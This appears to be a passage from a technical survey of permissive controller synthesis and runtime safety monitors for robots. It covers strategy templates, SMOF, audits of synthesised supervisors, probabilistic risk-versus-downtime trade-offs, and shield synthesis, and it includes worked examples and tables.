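The robot can also wait at Depot first. Leaving after one wait is a winning strategy, and so is leaving after a hundred. A maximally permissive strategy would have to allow any finite number of waits, so it would have to allow waiting at every step. But then it would also allow the robot to wait forever and never reach Dock. Any winning strategy must forbid waiting at some point, and another winning strategy can always allow one more wait.

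| Requirement, in addition to avoiding collisions | Moves allowed at Depot | Moves allowed at Junction | Does a maximally permissive strategy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Wait, Aisle | Depot, Dock, Annex | Yes |
| Dock must stay reachable | Wait, Aisle | Depot, Dock | Yes |
| The robot must reach Dock | Aisle; waiting a limited number of times | Dock; Depot a limited number of times | No |

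The second and third rows differ because nonblocking requires only one path to Dock, while the third requirement applies to every path. Allowing more behaviour leaves the path to Dock in place, so acceptable nonblocking strategies can be combined. Under the third requirement, combining infinitely many good strategies can create a bad path that none of them contained. This is why Ehlers and colleagues have to add both a plant and a maximal permissiveness requirement to the usual synthesis problem when they translate supervisory control into reactive synthesis.

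Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002), in *Permissive strategies: from parity games to safety games*, weaken the requirement so that a solution exists. They call a strategy permissive if it allows all the behaviours of every memoryless winning strategy. A memoryless strategy always makes the same choice in the same state, so it cannot wait at Depot three times and then leave. The only memoryless winning strategy in the example goes from Depot to Aisle and from Junction to Dock. A permissive strategy must allow this behaviour but doesn't have to allow any waiting.

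Bernet and colleagues prove that every parity game has a permissive strategy with finite memory, and they find one by converting the game into a larger safety game. In a parity game, every state has a number, and the system wins if the highest number it visits infinitely often is even. Many temporal requirements, including every formula of linear temporal logic, can be translated into parity games.

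### Strategy templates

Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, give the controller a set of conditions instead of a fixed strategy. Their templates contain three types of condition on the system's moves:

- The system must never make an unsafe move.
- It may make a co-live move only finitely often.
- A live group is a set of moves. If the system is infinitely often in a state where one of these moves starts, it must make moves from the group infinitely often.

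Suppose the robot has to visit Dock again and again. A template could declare the moves from Junction to Ramp and from Junction to Annex unsafe. It could put the move from Depot to Aisle in one live group and the move from Junction to Dock in another.

These conditions are enough to ensure that the robot visits Dock infinitely often. If it stopped visiting Dock, it would have to keep returning to Depot, because every remaining loop passes through Depot. By the first live group, it would then enter Aisle infinitely often. From Aisle, the surroundings could keep it away from Dock only by sending it to Junction each time. But by the second live group, it would then go from Junction to Dock infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption that it stopped visiting Dock.

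The template does not limit how long the robot may wait before each delivery, so it covers infinitely many winning strategies. A co-live move would be useful for a different goal, such as returning to Depot and staying there, because the robot may then leave Depot only finitely often.

Engineers can often add a new goal by combining two templates, or allow for a broken actuator by removing the moves that need it, without solving the whole game again. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that their method is incomplete, so it can miss winning strategies.

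Templates suit a controller better than a safety monitor. A monitor can block an unsafe move when the controller requests it, but there is no moment at which a waiting robot has broken a live-group condition, because it could still leave later. To enforce the condition, the monitor would need a deadline and a way to make the robot move.

### Why SMOF returns several strategies

SMOF requires safety and AG(EF), and a maximally permissive supervisor exists for both. SMOF still has no single best strategy because its interventions, such as a brake or a lock, remove whole groups of transitions, including harmless ones, whereas a supervisor can disable a single event.

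The factory robot's arm is an example. When the speed enters the margin with the arm folded, the only dangerous transition is the one in which the speed passes the limit just as the arm extends. The monitor can lock the arm or brake:

| Monitor's choice | Can the robot exceed the arm's speed limit with its arm folded? | Can it extend its arm in the margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the arm | Yes | No |
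| Brake | No | Yes |
| Block only the dangerous transition | Yes | Yes |

Locking and braking each allow something that the other forbids, so neither is more permissive. The option in the last row would be more permissive than both, but it needs one of Masson's "magical" interventions, which nobody can build. The monitor could sometimes lock and sometimes brake, but it would still have to give up one of the two abilities each time.

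The brake's sequential precondition also departs from the classical theory, in which each event is either controllable or uncontrollable. Here, the monitor's ability to keep the speed from passing the limit depends on its earlier actions.

Sometimes, however, one of SMOF's minimal strategies is strictly more permissive than another. The vehicle with the "freeze" had two minimal strategies, which differed only in whether the monitor locked the door or froze the vehicle while it was moving. Locking is strictly more permissive because it leaves the vehicle free to stop and freezing does not. SMOF could compare the transitions that its strategies allow and discard any strategy that is strictly more restrictive than another. This would remove the strategy that uses the freeze, but the engineer would still have to choose between the strategies for the arm.

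### The game version of SMOF

A game seems a natural model for a safety monitor. The monitor chooses interventions, and an adversary representing everything else chooses the next state from those the interventions still allow. In *Model-checking and Game Theory for the Synthesis of Safety Rules* (2015), Machin and colleagues compared two synthesis programs. One combined branch and bound with NuSMV, as SMOF does now. The other reformulated the problem as a game and solved it with TIGA, an extension of the model checker UPPAAL.

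The LAAS-CNRS team says it did not adopt the game version for performance reasons. An algorithm can solve a simple safety game in time proportional to the number of transitions, and the team's models have at most a few hundred states, so this does not show that games are generally too slow for the task. The performance problem may have come from the tool or from how the team had to encode the problem, especially since AG(EF) is not an ordinary winning condition for a game.

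Solving only the safety part as a game could still shorten the search when no intervention has a sequential precondition. This would give a list of safe choices for each state. For the vehicle that could hold its drive or lock its door, the list would have two entries for each of the two warning states: the necessary intervention alone, or both together. The 2 × 2 = 4 combinations are the four safe strategies that the tree search found among 16 candidates. A program would then have to test only these four for permissiveness. It would have to test each combination as a whole, because whether a path to a useful state exists depends on all the rules together.

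### An audit of synthesised supervisors

*Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, September 2026) examines what can go wrong when a program derives a robot's behaviour from a specification. Its supervisors are task controllers, not safety monitors. A supervisor activates one capability at a time, such as moving or grasping, and waits for it to report success or failure before activating the next. The team's open-source software generates these supervisors as state machines for robots that run ROS 2.

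The specifications have the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, the system must satisfy these guarantees". Such a specification is realisable if some strategy satisfies the guarantees against every environment that satisfies the assumptions. The assumptions are necessary because no robot can finish its task if the environment makes every attempt fail.

One version of the specifications assumes that repeated attempts eventually succeed. In simplified form, the assumption for a movement is

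`GF(move active → next(move completed))`

GF means "infinitely often". The formula is true at any step where the robot is not trying to move. In two of the domains, the supervisor has to log each failure before it retries, and the formula is true during every logging step. The environment can therefore make every attempt fail without violating the assumption, so the specification is unrealisable.

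The natural repair is a "pending" flag, which comes on when the robot attempts a movement and stays on until a movement succeeds:

`GF(move pending → next(move completed))`

Logging a failure no longer satisfies the assumption, and the specification becomes realisable. However, the supervisor controls whether to try again. If it does not retry after a failure, the flag stays on, and no movement can succeed because none is under way. The environment then cannot satisfy its assumption, so the supervisor wins the game without having to reach the goal.

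Conner and colleagues found this in a simulated robot that had to bring butter and bread from a kitchen to a dining table. One strategy contained a three-state loop in which the robot kept activating the capability for placing an item and never tried to move again. No transition led out of the loop, so the robot could not finish the task.

The team wrote an auditor to detect such strategies by examining the finished strategy as a graph. It checks whether the supervisor follows the protocol of one activation and one outcome, whether it can reach a state with no next step, and whether it can enter a "goal-unreachable trap", a loop from which no path leads to the goal. The trap check is close to testing AG(EF(*goal*)) on the strategy after synthesis. If the auditor confirms a defect, the software does not generate a controller.

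The team's earlier software had taken a different approach, which changes the guarantee instead of the assumption. Under this "System-Goal" version, the supervisor must infinitely often either be at its goal or see an attempt fail. The study compared the versions with two ways of encoding the capabilities:

| Task | Attempts eventually succeed, no flag | Attempts eventually succeed, with flag | System-Goal, no flag |
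|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee maker with possible failures | Passes the audit | Passes the audit | Passes the audit |
| River-crossing puzzle | Unrealisable | Passes the audit | Passes the audit |
| Delivery robot | Unrealisable | Trap | Passes the audit |
| Delivery robot that must open doors | Unrealisable (one encoding) | Trap (one encoding) | Passes the audit |
| Quadcopter | Passes the audit | Trap | Passes the audit |

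For the delivery robot without doors, the auditor found a trap in all 44 strategies that used the flag. These strategies came from two encodings of one task, each with its variables declared in 22 different orders, so they are not independent cases, but they do show that the traps did not depend on one particular ordering. The same defect also appeared in the models of the robot with doors and the quadcopter. All the strategies came from a single synthesis program, slugs. A realisable specification can have many winning strategies, so another program might pick one without a trap, though nothing in the specification would require it to.

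The team tried to close the loophole by adding a guarantee that the supervisor keeps retrying while a flag is on. In the delivery task, slugs still returned the same strategy with the same trap, because the new guarantee, like the old one, applies only if the environment satisfies its assumptions, and the supervisor was already preventing the environment from satisfying them.

Engineers can check before synthesis whether a specification is well-separated, meaning that the system cannot force the environment to break the assumptions made about it. Every trap in the study came from a specification that failed this test, but several specifications that failed it still produced strategies that passed the audit. The team also rewrote the rule that the delivery robot carries only one item at a time. This made five of the seven specifications they tested well-separated, but slugs produced exactly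 the same strategies as before. The test is therefore useful for finding a suspicious assumption, but engineers still need to examine the strategy itself.

SMOF avoids this loophole because its permissiveness requirement does not depend on the environment behaving as assumed. A strategy that traps the robot fails AG(EF(*req*)) during synthesis. The monitor's model still contains assumptions, such as the constraint that only the robot's own gripper can put a box on its base, but a strategy cannot satisfy the requirement by making them false.

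Passing the audit, like satisfying AG(EF), establishes only that a path to the goal exists, not that the robot will take it. The System-Goal version guarantees progress towards the goal only when the total number of failures is finite, so it permits the robot never to reach its goal if attempts keep failing.

Conner and colleagues also flew a quadcopter more than a dozen times under two of the synthesised supervisors. When the external tracking system briefly lost the aircraft, the supervisor logged the failure and landed it, as the audited strategy required. They describe the flights as exploratory and did not systematically record the outcomes for each supervisor. The quadcopter's audit counted both "finished" and "failed" as goals, so a supervisor that could only abort its mission would have passed the trap check.

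## Comparing strategies by probability and cost

Suppose a delivery robot shares a workshop with people, and someone comes within 3 metres of it about 20 times per shift. Its designers are considering two monitors. An early-stop monitor halts the robot at every such encounter, and an operator then restarts it. A slow-down monitor slows the robot at 3 metres and halts it only if the person comes within 1 metre, which happens in about two of the 20 encounters. (The example and its figures are invented.)

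Both monitors pass SMOF's tests. In a model with perfect sensors and brakes, neither lets the robot hit anyone, and the robot can always move again after a restart, so AG(EF(*move*)) holds for both. But the early-stop monitor interrupts the work ten times as often. SMOF compares strategies by counting the states in which each monitor intervenes. This count would not show the difference, because it does not include how often the robot enters those states.

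### Adding probabilities to the model

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a transition model in which each state offers one or more actions, and each action has a probability of leading to each possible next state. Engineers can also give an action a cost, such as the minutes it takes. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state. Once engineers fix a policy, chance alone determines which possible next state follows. The model is then a Markov chain, and a program can calculate the probability of an accident or the expected total cost.

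In the workshop, the state "person within 3 metres" has two actions. Stopping leads to a harmless halt with probability 0.99999 and to an injury with probability 0.00001, because sensors and brakes sometimes fail. Slowing down leads back to free driving with probability 0.89998, to "person within 1 metre" with probability 0.1, and to an injury with probability 0.00002. Slowing down loses 0.1 minutes and a restart loses 2 minutes.

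The early-stop monitor therefore loses 20 × 2 = 40 minutes per shift, and the slow-down monitor loses 20 × 0.1 + 2 × 2 = 6 minutes. The probability of an injury per shift is about 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 with the early-stop monitor and 20 × 0.00002 = 0.0004 with the slow-down monitor.

One strategy dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Here neither strategy dominates the other, so the designers have to choose. The slow-down monitor saves 34 minutes per shift but results in one additional injury per 5,000 shifts, or one for about every 2,800 hours of work gained. The calculation quantifies this trade-off but doesn't determine whether it is acceptable.

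The result changes if restarting the robot is itself dangerous, since the operator has to walk up to it. Suppose each restart injures the operator with probability 1 in 50,000:

| | Early stop | Slow down |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts per shift | 20 | 2 |
| Expected minutes lost per shift | 40 | 6 |
| Probability of injury per shift, if restarts are harmless | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |
| Probability of injury per shift, if restarts carry a risk | 0.0006 | 0.00044 |

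The slow-down monitor now dominates. The early-stop monitor looks more cautious, but it sends the operator to the robot ten times as often.

Comparing the monitors requires a cost or a deadline as well as probabilities. In a finite Markov chain, if every state the robot can reach has a path to a state where it moves, the robot will eventually move again with probability 1. Fixed probabilities rule out the endless bad luck that the fairness assumption excluded earlier. Ignoring injuries, the probability that the robot eventually moves again would therefore be 1 under both monitors, however long each one makes it wait.

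### Penalties for forbidden actions

A policy prescribes one action per state, which is too restrictive for a monitor because the controller must be free to choose. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) instead shows how to compute "multi-strategies", which specify a set of actions the controller may take in each state. It models systems as stochastic games, which extend MDPs with a second player that represents the environment.

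A multi-strategy is sound if the requirement holds no matter which allowed actions the controller takes or what the environment does. The requirement can limit the probability of reaching certain states, or the expected total of a quantity such as time or energy.

To measure permissiveness, the engineers assign a penalty ψ(*s*, *a*) to forbidding action *a* in state *s*, with higher values for actions that matter more. The synthesis problem is to find a sound multi-strategy with the lowest total penalty. There are two ways to calculate the total:

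- A static penalty adds up ψ(*s*, *a*) for every forbidden action in every state.
- A dynamic penalty is the expected sum along a run, so a forbidden action counts each time the system reaches the state where it would have been available. The calculation assumes the allowed choices and the environment that make this sum largest.

Dräger and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that moves between four locations while a second robot may get in its way. The first robot must reach its destination in at most 5 moves on average. One route takes 3.5 moves on average and another takes 5. A sound multi-strategy can leave both routes open and forbid only a northward move at one location. With a penalty of 1 for each forbidden move, the total static penalty is 1. If the limit is 16 moves instead of 5, the northward move is acceptable too, and the penalty falls to 0.

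With penalties, engineers can rank strategies that the older definition of permissiveness does not rank, such as locking the factory robot's arm and braking. If they gave a penalty of 5 to losing the higher speed and 1 to losing the use of the arm, locking would be preferred. The engineers have to justify those numbers, however, and Dräger and colleagues point out that penalties are for comparison and need not mean anything by themselves.

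Dynamic penalties seem more informative for a monitor because they reflect how often a restriction applies. However, if a robot works indefinitely and keeps returning to a state with a forbidden action, the expected sum of penalties is infinite, so the engineers would have to model a single job or shift.

A multi-strategy can also be randomised, so that it chooses the set of allowed actions by chance. This can lower the penalty. In the four-location example, withholding an action only 70 per cent of the time reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.7. But with static penalties, there may be no best randomised multi-strategy, for much the same reason that there was no maximally permissive strategy for the robot waiting at its depot. If the multi-strategy forbids waiting with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, the robot will eventually leave with probability 1. Lowering that 1 per cent to any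 smaller value above zero reduces the penalty and still ensures this, but at exactly zero the robot may wait forever. Randomised rules also seem a poor fit for a safety monitor, since a certifier would have to accept a monitor that sometimes allows an action and sometimes forbids it in the same situation.

Finding the best multi-strategy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the model. Dräger and colleagues prove this by translating the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, into this one. Forbidding an action corresponds to packing an item. The penalty for forbidding the action is the item's weight, and the contribution to meeting the requirement is its value.

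In practice, they write the problem as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A variable *y*(*s*, *a*) is 1 if the multi-strategy allows action *a* in state *s* and 0 if it forbids it. For static penalties, apart from a tie-breaking term, the solver minimises

`Σ (1 − y(s,a)) · ψ(s,a)`

while further constraints keep the worst-case expected total within the required limit. The solver produces a series of increasingly permissive solutions, all of them sound, so engineers can stop it early.

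The team tested the method on six case studies. The table gives the largest model for each, with the time for finding a single ordinary strategy and the time for finding the best deterministic multi-strategy with Gurobi, which the team found the more efficient of two solvers overall:

| Case study | Requirement | States | One strategy | Multi-strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Services run on the preferred machines with probability at least 0.999 | 34,953 | 0.10 s | 4.73 s |
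| Stock-price app | Limit on expected response time | 23,137 | 0.93 s | 47.62 s |
| Local power grid | A user breaks the load-sharing protocol with probability at most 0.1 | 62,245 | 5.64 s | 19.40 s |
| Investor | At least 90 per cent of the maximum expected profit | 21,593 | 2.20 s | 208.95 s |
| Team formation | A task succeeds with probability at least 0.9999 | 96,666 | 0.83 s | 3.84 s |
| Sensor network | Nodes agree with probability at least 0.9999 | 1,240 | 0.05 s | 1.65 s |

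These models are far larger than SMOF's, although the number of states alone does not predict how long the computation takes. In the power grid, tightening the limit from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the penalty from 52 to 186, which shows how much freedom the stricter requirement removes. For the app, the multi-strategy always left at least two data sources to choose from, in case one failed. None of the six cases is a safety monitor for a robot, so they are evidence that the computation is feasible but not that the penalties would reflect a robot's lost work.

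### A welding cell shared with a person

*Verified synthesis of optimal safety controllers for human-robot collaboration* (Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues, 2022) weighs risk against lost work in a welding cell at a British company. An operator and a robot arm exchange workpieces at a workbench, and the arm carries them to a spot welder. *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots* (Gleirscher and Calinescu, 2020) presented an earlier version of the method.

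The hazard analysis lists three accidents: the arm hits the operator hard, the arm touches the operator, or sparks burn the operator. It also lists four situations that can lead to them:

- The operator and the robot use the workbench at the same time.
- The operator reaches onto the workbench while the robot is away from it.
- The operator enters the guarded area while the robot or the welder is active.
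- The operator is close to the welding spot while both are working.

For each situation, the safety controller can change the robot's safety mode, change what the machines are doing, or warn the operator. The modes include a full stop, a monitored stop with the arm still powered, hand guidance by the operator, a limit on power and force, and a speed that depends on the operator's distance. After the operator leaves, the controller resumes the cell's work in stages. The engineers scored each response for disruption, nuisance to the operator and effort. An emergency stop with a visual warning, for example, has a disruption score of 9, compared with 7.5 for a monitored stop.

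The MDP includes human error and sensor failure. The team assumed a 10 per cent chance that the operator enters the cell knowing that the machines are active, and a 5 per cent chance that the range finder misses this. If the operator is close to the active welder and the controller fails to react in time, the chance of an accident is 20 per cent. As a simplified example, if the operator went straight to the welder after entering, the chance of an accident after an undetected entry would be 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, each time the operator could enter.

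One of the properties the team proposes to check resembles task-based permissiveness:

`AG(hazard → P>p [F goal])`

It means whenever a hazard occurs, the cell will still finish its production cycle with a probability above *p*. The corresponding part of AG(EF(*goal*)) requires only a probability above zero. The threshold matters because an accident ends the cycle, so the probability of finishing can be less than 1 even though a path to the goal exists.

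The team selected controllers in two ways. In the first, the model checker PRISM searched for the best policies of the whole MDP. Such a policy also fixes the operator's choices, so the controller's safety depends on the operator making those choices. In the second, the team gave the operator's possible choices equal probabilities, and EvoChecker, an evolutionary search tool, varied the controller's options to find low risk, low nuisance, and high productivity relative to disruption and effort. The output is a Pareto front, a set of controllers none of which dominates another, and the engineers choose one of them.

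With PRISM, the team also compared 18 combinations of responses to three of the hazards. The response to an operator close to the welder made no difference in this model, which leaves six distinct results:

| Both at the workbench | Operator in the guarded area | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Full stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit power and force | Full stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Full stop | Limit power and force | 46.26 | 49 |
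| Full stop | Adapt speed to distance | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit power and force | Limit power and force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit power and force | Adapt speed to distance | 51.42 | 68 |
| No safety controller | No safety controller | 64.19 | 291 |

The most productive controller is almost 40 per cent more productive than the one that always stops, and about 20 per cent less productive than the cell without a safety controller. Pairing a full stop with an adapted speed is dominated, because limiting power and force in both situations gives more productivity and less risk. The other five combinations trade productivity against risk. Replacing the full stop at the workbench with a limit on power and force adds 7.69 units of productivity and 9 units of risk. The next step up in productivity adds only 1.51 units but another 40 units of risk, so an engineer would need a strong reason to take it.

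The risk figures are sums of scores that the engineers assigned to actions, not numbers of injuries, and a score of zero does not mean that an accident is impossible. In the EvoChecker version, the team calculated the probability of returning from a hazardous state to safety without an accident. It averaged 87 per cent without the controller and 97 per cent with it, and the team concludes that the controller reduces accidents by 77 per cent. But the average weights all states equally, however rarely the cell enters them, so it does not give an accident rate per shift. In the worst state, the probability was 63 per cent with or without the controller.

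When PRISM optimised only for productivity and the chance of finishing the tasks, four of the seven risk models produced a policy with at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain. When the objectives concerned the controller's own actions, six of the seven models gave complete freedom from accidents.

The team then translated a chosen controller into code and ran it 100 times in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the cell, because the pandemic had closed the laboratory. The controller met the tested requirements every time. The team also simulated a second operator, whom the model does not include. While the controller dealt with the first operator at the workbench, the second walked up to the active welder, and the controller neither warned that person nor switched the welder off. As with the worker who puts a box on the factory robot by hand, the model leaves out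 a step that leads to the accident, so its probabilities don't account for it.

### Newer work on risk and downtime

In *Safety Controller Synthesis for a Mobile Manufacturing Cobot*, Stefanakos, Calinescu and Douthwaite (2022) applied probabilistic model checking to a robot that moves between work stations. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend from verifying finished systems towards synthesising controllers. In one of its examples, robots in offices and care homes repeat the calculation while they operate, as their maps change.

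*Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025) nests one probability inside another, much as universal permissiveness nests EF inside AG. Its example is a robot that must cross a floor with dangerous edges, which gets more slippery towards them. An ordinary requirement limits only the risk calculated from the starting point, so a policy could satisfy it and still sometimes lead the robot into a very risky position. The nested requirement is that at every step the robot still has at least a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the edges until it reaches its goal. The program maximises the probability that this holds throughout the run.

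Other researchers try to reduce the lost time. *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics* (2025) aims to adjust the robot's motion when someone enters its workspace and to reserve the full stop for high-risk operations. *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* (2025) observes that a task planner unaware of safety can make safety stops more frequent, because its plans put people and robots in each other's way. The minutes lost therefore depend on the planner as well as the monitor. In the workshop example, a route with 10 encounters per shift instead of 20 would halve the early-stop monitor's losses without changing its rules.

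### When the probabilities are guesses

The main objection to ranking strategies this way is that the numbers may have no solid basis. Gleirscher and colleagues admit that they had to use best guesses because accident data for the application was generally unavailable and they could not collect any in the laboratory. They reply that their method depends more on the correct order, such as which safety mode is more dangerous, than on exact values. This is reasonable for finding dominated strategies, but it does not help in choosing between 9 and 49 units of risk, where the size of the difference matters.

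Gleirscher and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, guarantee acceptable risk only under assumptions that err on the safe side. Such assumptions work for checking one controller against a limit, but when ranking controllers, it may be unclear which assumptions err on the safe side. In the workshop, a pessimistic estimate of the restart risk favours the slow-down monitor, while doubling the injury probability at each encounter favours the early-stop monitor, even if the restart risk stays at its value in the table.

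A sensitivity analysis shows which estimates affect the choice of monitor. The two monitors are equally dangerous when 0.0002 + 20*r* = 0.0004 + 2*r*, where *r* is the probability of injury per restart. This gives *r* = 0.000011, or about 1 in 90,000. The designers only have to judge whether the real value is above or below that figure. If they are confident that it is above, the slow-down monitor dominates.

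Interval models include this uncertainty in the calculation. The engineers enter a range for each probability, and the program computes the best and worst results the ranges permit. If *r* lies between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 50,000, the probability of injury per shift is between 0.0003 and 0.0006 with the early-stop monitor, and between 0.00041 and 0.00044 with the slow-down monitor. The slow-down monitor has the lower worst-case probability of injury, but the engineers cannot conclude from the data that it is safer.

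Measurements can replace some of the guesses. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta et al., 2026) uses a statistical method to control errors in predicting how safe a robot is as it moves among people, and adjusts the robot's safety margin to the situation. In navigation experiments, the robot had considerably fewer collisions than with other methods and still usually reached its goal.

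Common events are much easier to measure than rare ones. With 20 encounters per shift, a week of logs gives a usable estimate of the minutes lost. At one shift a day, an injury that happens once in 5,000 shifts would take more than 13 years to appear, on average. This is a reason to treat safety as a hard constraint and use expected cost only to choose among the strategies that satisfy it. Engineers could take SMOF's list of safe strategies, estimate the minutes lost under each from the robot's logs, and pick the strategy with the lowest estimate. A wrong estimate would then waste time but would not invalidate the safety proof.

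However, the proof assumes working sensors and brakes, and the two workshop monitors differ in safety only when these fail. Both would satisfy the hard constraint, so the engineers would pick the slow-down monitor because it loses only 6 minutes. If restarts are harmless, this choice doubles the probability of an injury. To rule it out, the engineers would also have to set a limit on that probability, such as 0.0003 per shift. To check that limit, they would again need to estimate how often the equipment fails.

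## Shields: correcting a controller's actions as little as possible

A SMOF strategy fixes in advance what the monitor does in each warning state. A shield instead sits between the controller and the machine and checks each command. It passes safe commands on unchanged and immediately replaces any that would lead to a violation.

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues developed the method for hardware designs that are too complex to verify. A shield must ensure correctness: its output always satisfies a short list of critical properties, even when the controller's output does not. It must also ensure minimum interference, changing the controller's output only when necessary, and then as little as possible.

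The second requirement matters because the controller probably does many useful things that the properties don't cover, and the shield should preserve them. Minimum interference is stricter than transparency because it also limits what the shield may do after the controller makes a mistake.

The shield has to work with any controller, so the engineers don't need a model of the controller or access to its code. They can also replace the controller without computing a new shield.

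### A short run at a traffic light

Bloem and colleagues use a crossing between a highway and a farm road as an example. The lights must satisfy three properties:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- Both roads have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both are red.

The team took an existing traffic light controller and added two bugs. At one rare moment, it switches green directly from the farm road to the highway. When an emergency vehicle approaches, it turns only the highway red. This is part of a run with both bugs:

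| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller's output (highway / farm road) | Shield's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | No | red / green | red / green |
| 7 | No | green / red | **red / red** |
| 8 | No | green / red | green / red |
| 9 | No | green / red | green / red |
| 10 | No | red / red | red / red |
| 11 | No | red / red | red / red |
| 12 | Yes | red / green | **red / red** |
| 13 | No | red / red | red / red |

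Turning both roads red in step 7 takes only one correction. The shield could also have kept the farm road green, but the controller's output in step 8 would then have been another direct switch, which the shield would have had to correct too.

After step 7, the shield cannot determine which of the two permitted outputs a correct controller would have given, so it tracks both possibilities. The output in step 8 is permitted only after both roads have been red, so the shield rules out the other possibility. It registers a second violation only if an output is inconsistent with every possibility it is tracking.

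### Recovering within k steps

A *k*-stabilising shield may change the output for at most *k* consecutive steps, starting with the step in which a violation occurs. With *k* = 3 and a violation in step 10, it may change the output in steps 10, 11 and 12.

If the controller commits a second violation in step 11 or 12, the shield enters a fail-safe mode and stays there. It still enforces the critical properties, but it no longer has to limit its changes. A violation in step 13 or later starts a new recovery period. A 1-stabilising shield, like the one at the traffic light, never enters the fail-safe mode.

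This rule relies on violations being rare. Bloem and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts the count after every violation and has no fail-safe mode, but this requirement is stricter, so a suitable shield is less likely to exist.

To compute a shield, their program solves a safety game. The opponent chooses the inputs and the controller's output at each step, and the shield chooses the final output. The game keeps track of four things:

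1. the states the properties could be in, judging by the controller's outputs;
2. the number of recovery steps left, or the fact that the shield is in fail-safe mode;
3. whether the shield changed the last output;
4. the state the properties are actually in, given the shield's outputs.

The shield loses if its output breaks a property or if it changes the controller's output when it is neither recovering nor in fail-safe mode. A winning strategy for this game is a *k*-stabilising shield. The program starts with *k* = 1 and increases *k* by one each time there is no winning strategy.

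The shield starts recovery as soon as the controller's output would make a later violation unavoidable in the worst case, which can be before any property is broken. If it waited longer, it might be unable to prevent the violation, because it can change outputs but not inputs.

Sometimes no value of *k* is large enough. Suppose a machine must stay in mode A forever or in mode B forever, and the controller's first output fits neither. The shield has to choose a mode, but the controller may select the other mode at every later step, so the shield would have to correct it forever after a single mistake.

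### Few corrections and no deliveries

Minimum interference depends on how the shield's output differs from the controller's, while SMOF's permissiveness depends on which states the robot can still reach, whatever its controller does. The delivery robot from the safety game shows why neither criterion is enough.

The robot drives from Depot through Aisle to Junction. From there it can go back to Depot, on to Dock to make its delivery, into Annex, which has no way out, or up Ramp, where it risks a collision. Suppose that the direct way from Aisle to Dock is closed, so every trip leads to Junction. Suppose also that the controller always commands Ramp at Junction. The shield has to replace this command, and there are three safe replacements:

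| Replacement for Ramp | Commands changed | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Annex | One in the whole run | None |
| Depot | One per trip | None |
| Dock | One per trip | One per trip |

The replacements each change one command, so they are equally small at the moment of correction. But Annex leads to the fewest corrections over the whole run, because the robot never returns to Junction.

SMOF's requirement AG(EF(*Dock*)) rules out Annex, since no path leads from there to Dock, but it allows Depot. As long as the shield also blocks the controller's own commands to enter Annex, the robot always has a path to Dock, because the controller could command Dock on the robot's next trip. This controller never does, so the robot goes back and forth between Depot and Junction forever.

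Similarly, *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that in continuous motion, a shield that intervenes only when the controller is about to take an unsafe action may make the system oscillate at the edge of the safe region.

### Shields that enforce progress

In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) add liveness to shielding, so that the shield also ensures that something good eventually happens. They build their shields from strategy templates, whose live groups are the moves that the system must keep making. These groups have no deadline, and the shields compensate for this by counting.

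The method applies to controllers that give each action a probability, as many learned controllers do. The shield sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero. Each time the robot reaches a state where a live group applies and takes none of the live actions, the shield adds a fixed amount γ to the weight of those actions for the next visit. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

Suppose the controller at Junction chooses Ramp with probability 0.80, Depot with 0.18 and Dock with 0.02. This example leaves out Annex. After *n* visits without a delivery, the weight of Dock is 0.02 + γ*n*, and the weight of Depot is still 0.18.

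| Earlier visits without a delivery | Chance of Dock, γ = 0.01 | Chance of Dock, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 40% |
| 4 | 25% | 70% |
| 10 | 40% | 85% |

The shield also removes any action whose chance has fallen to a small threshold. With a threshold of 5 per cent and γ = 0.1, it removes Depot after 34 visits without a delivery, and the robot then has to go to Dock. Operators can change γ while the robot is running, for example to send it to a charging station more urgently when its battery is low.

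Anand and colleagues prove that a small enough γ keeps the controller's reward as close as desired to the unshielded optimum. For rewards averaged over an endless run, the proof requires every state to be reachable from every other, so that the robot can always get back to the reward after a detour to the goal. SMOF's generic permissiveness requires essentially the same of the non-catastrophic states.

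They tested the shields on 383 randomly generated grids, with a robot trained only to collect rewards and a shield that made it keep returning to a target area. They compared this with adding random variation to the robot's choices until it came across the target by chance. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the target far more often. Raising γ increased the visits further but reduced the reward, especially when the target was far from the rewards.

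The team could not obtain the tools for the most closely related shields, so the experiment does not show whether their own shield performs better. They also tested it on a simulated lunar lander whose controller landed safely but not always on the landing pad. A safety shield would not change this, because landing beside the pad is safe. The team therefore added landing on the pad as a goal, but they published recordings of the landings without a success rate.

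### When to hand control back

*SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) presents a programming framework that temporarily replaces the whole controller instead of correcting single commands. Each protected module has an advanced controller that performs well but is uncertified, a certified safe controller that performs less well, and a decision module. The decision module checks the robot's state at regular intervals and switches to the safe controller if the robot could violate the safety requirement before the next check.

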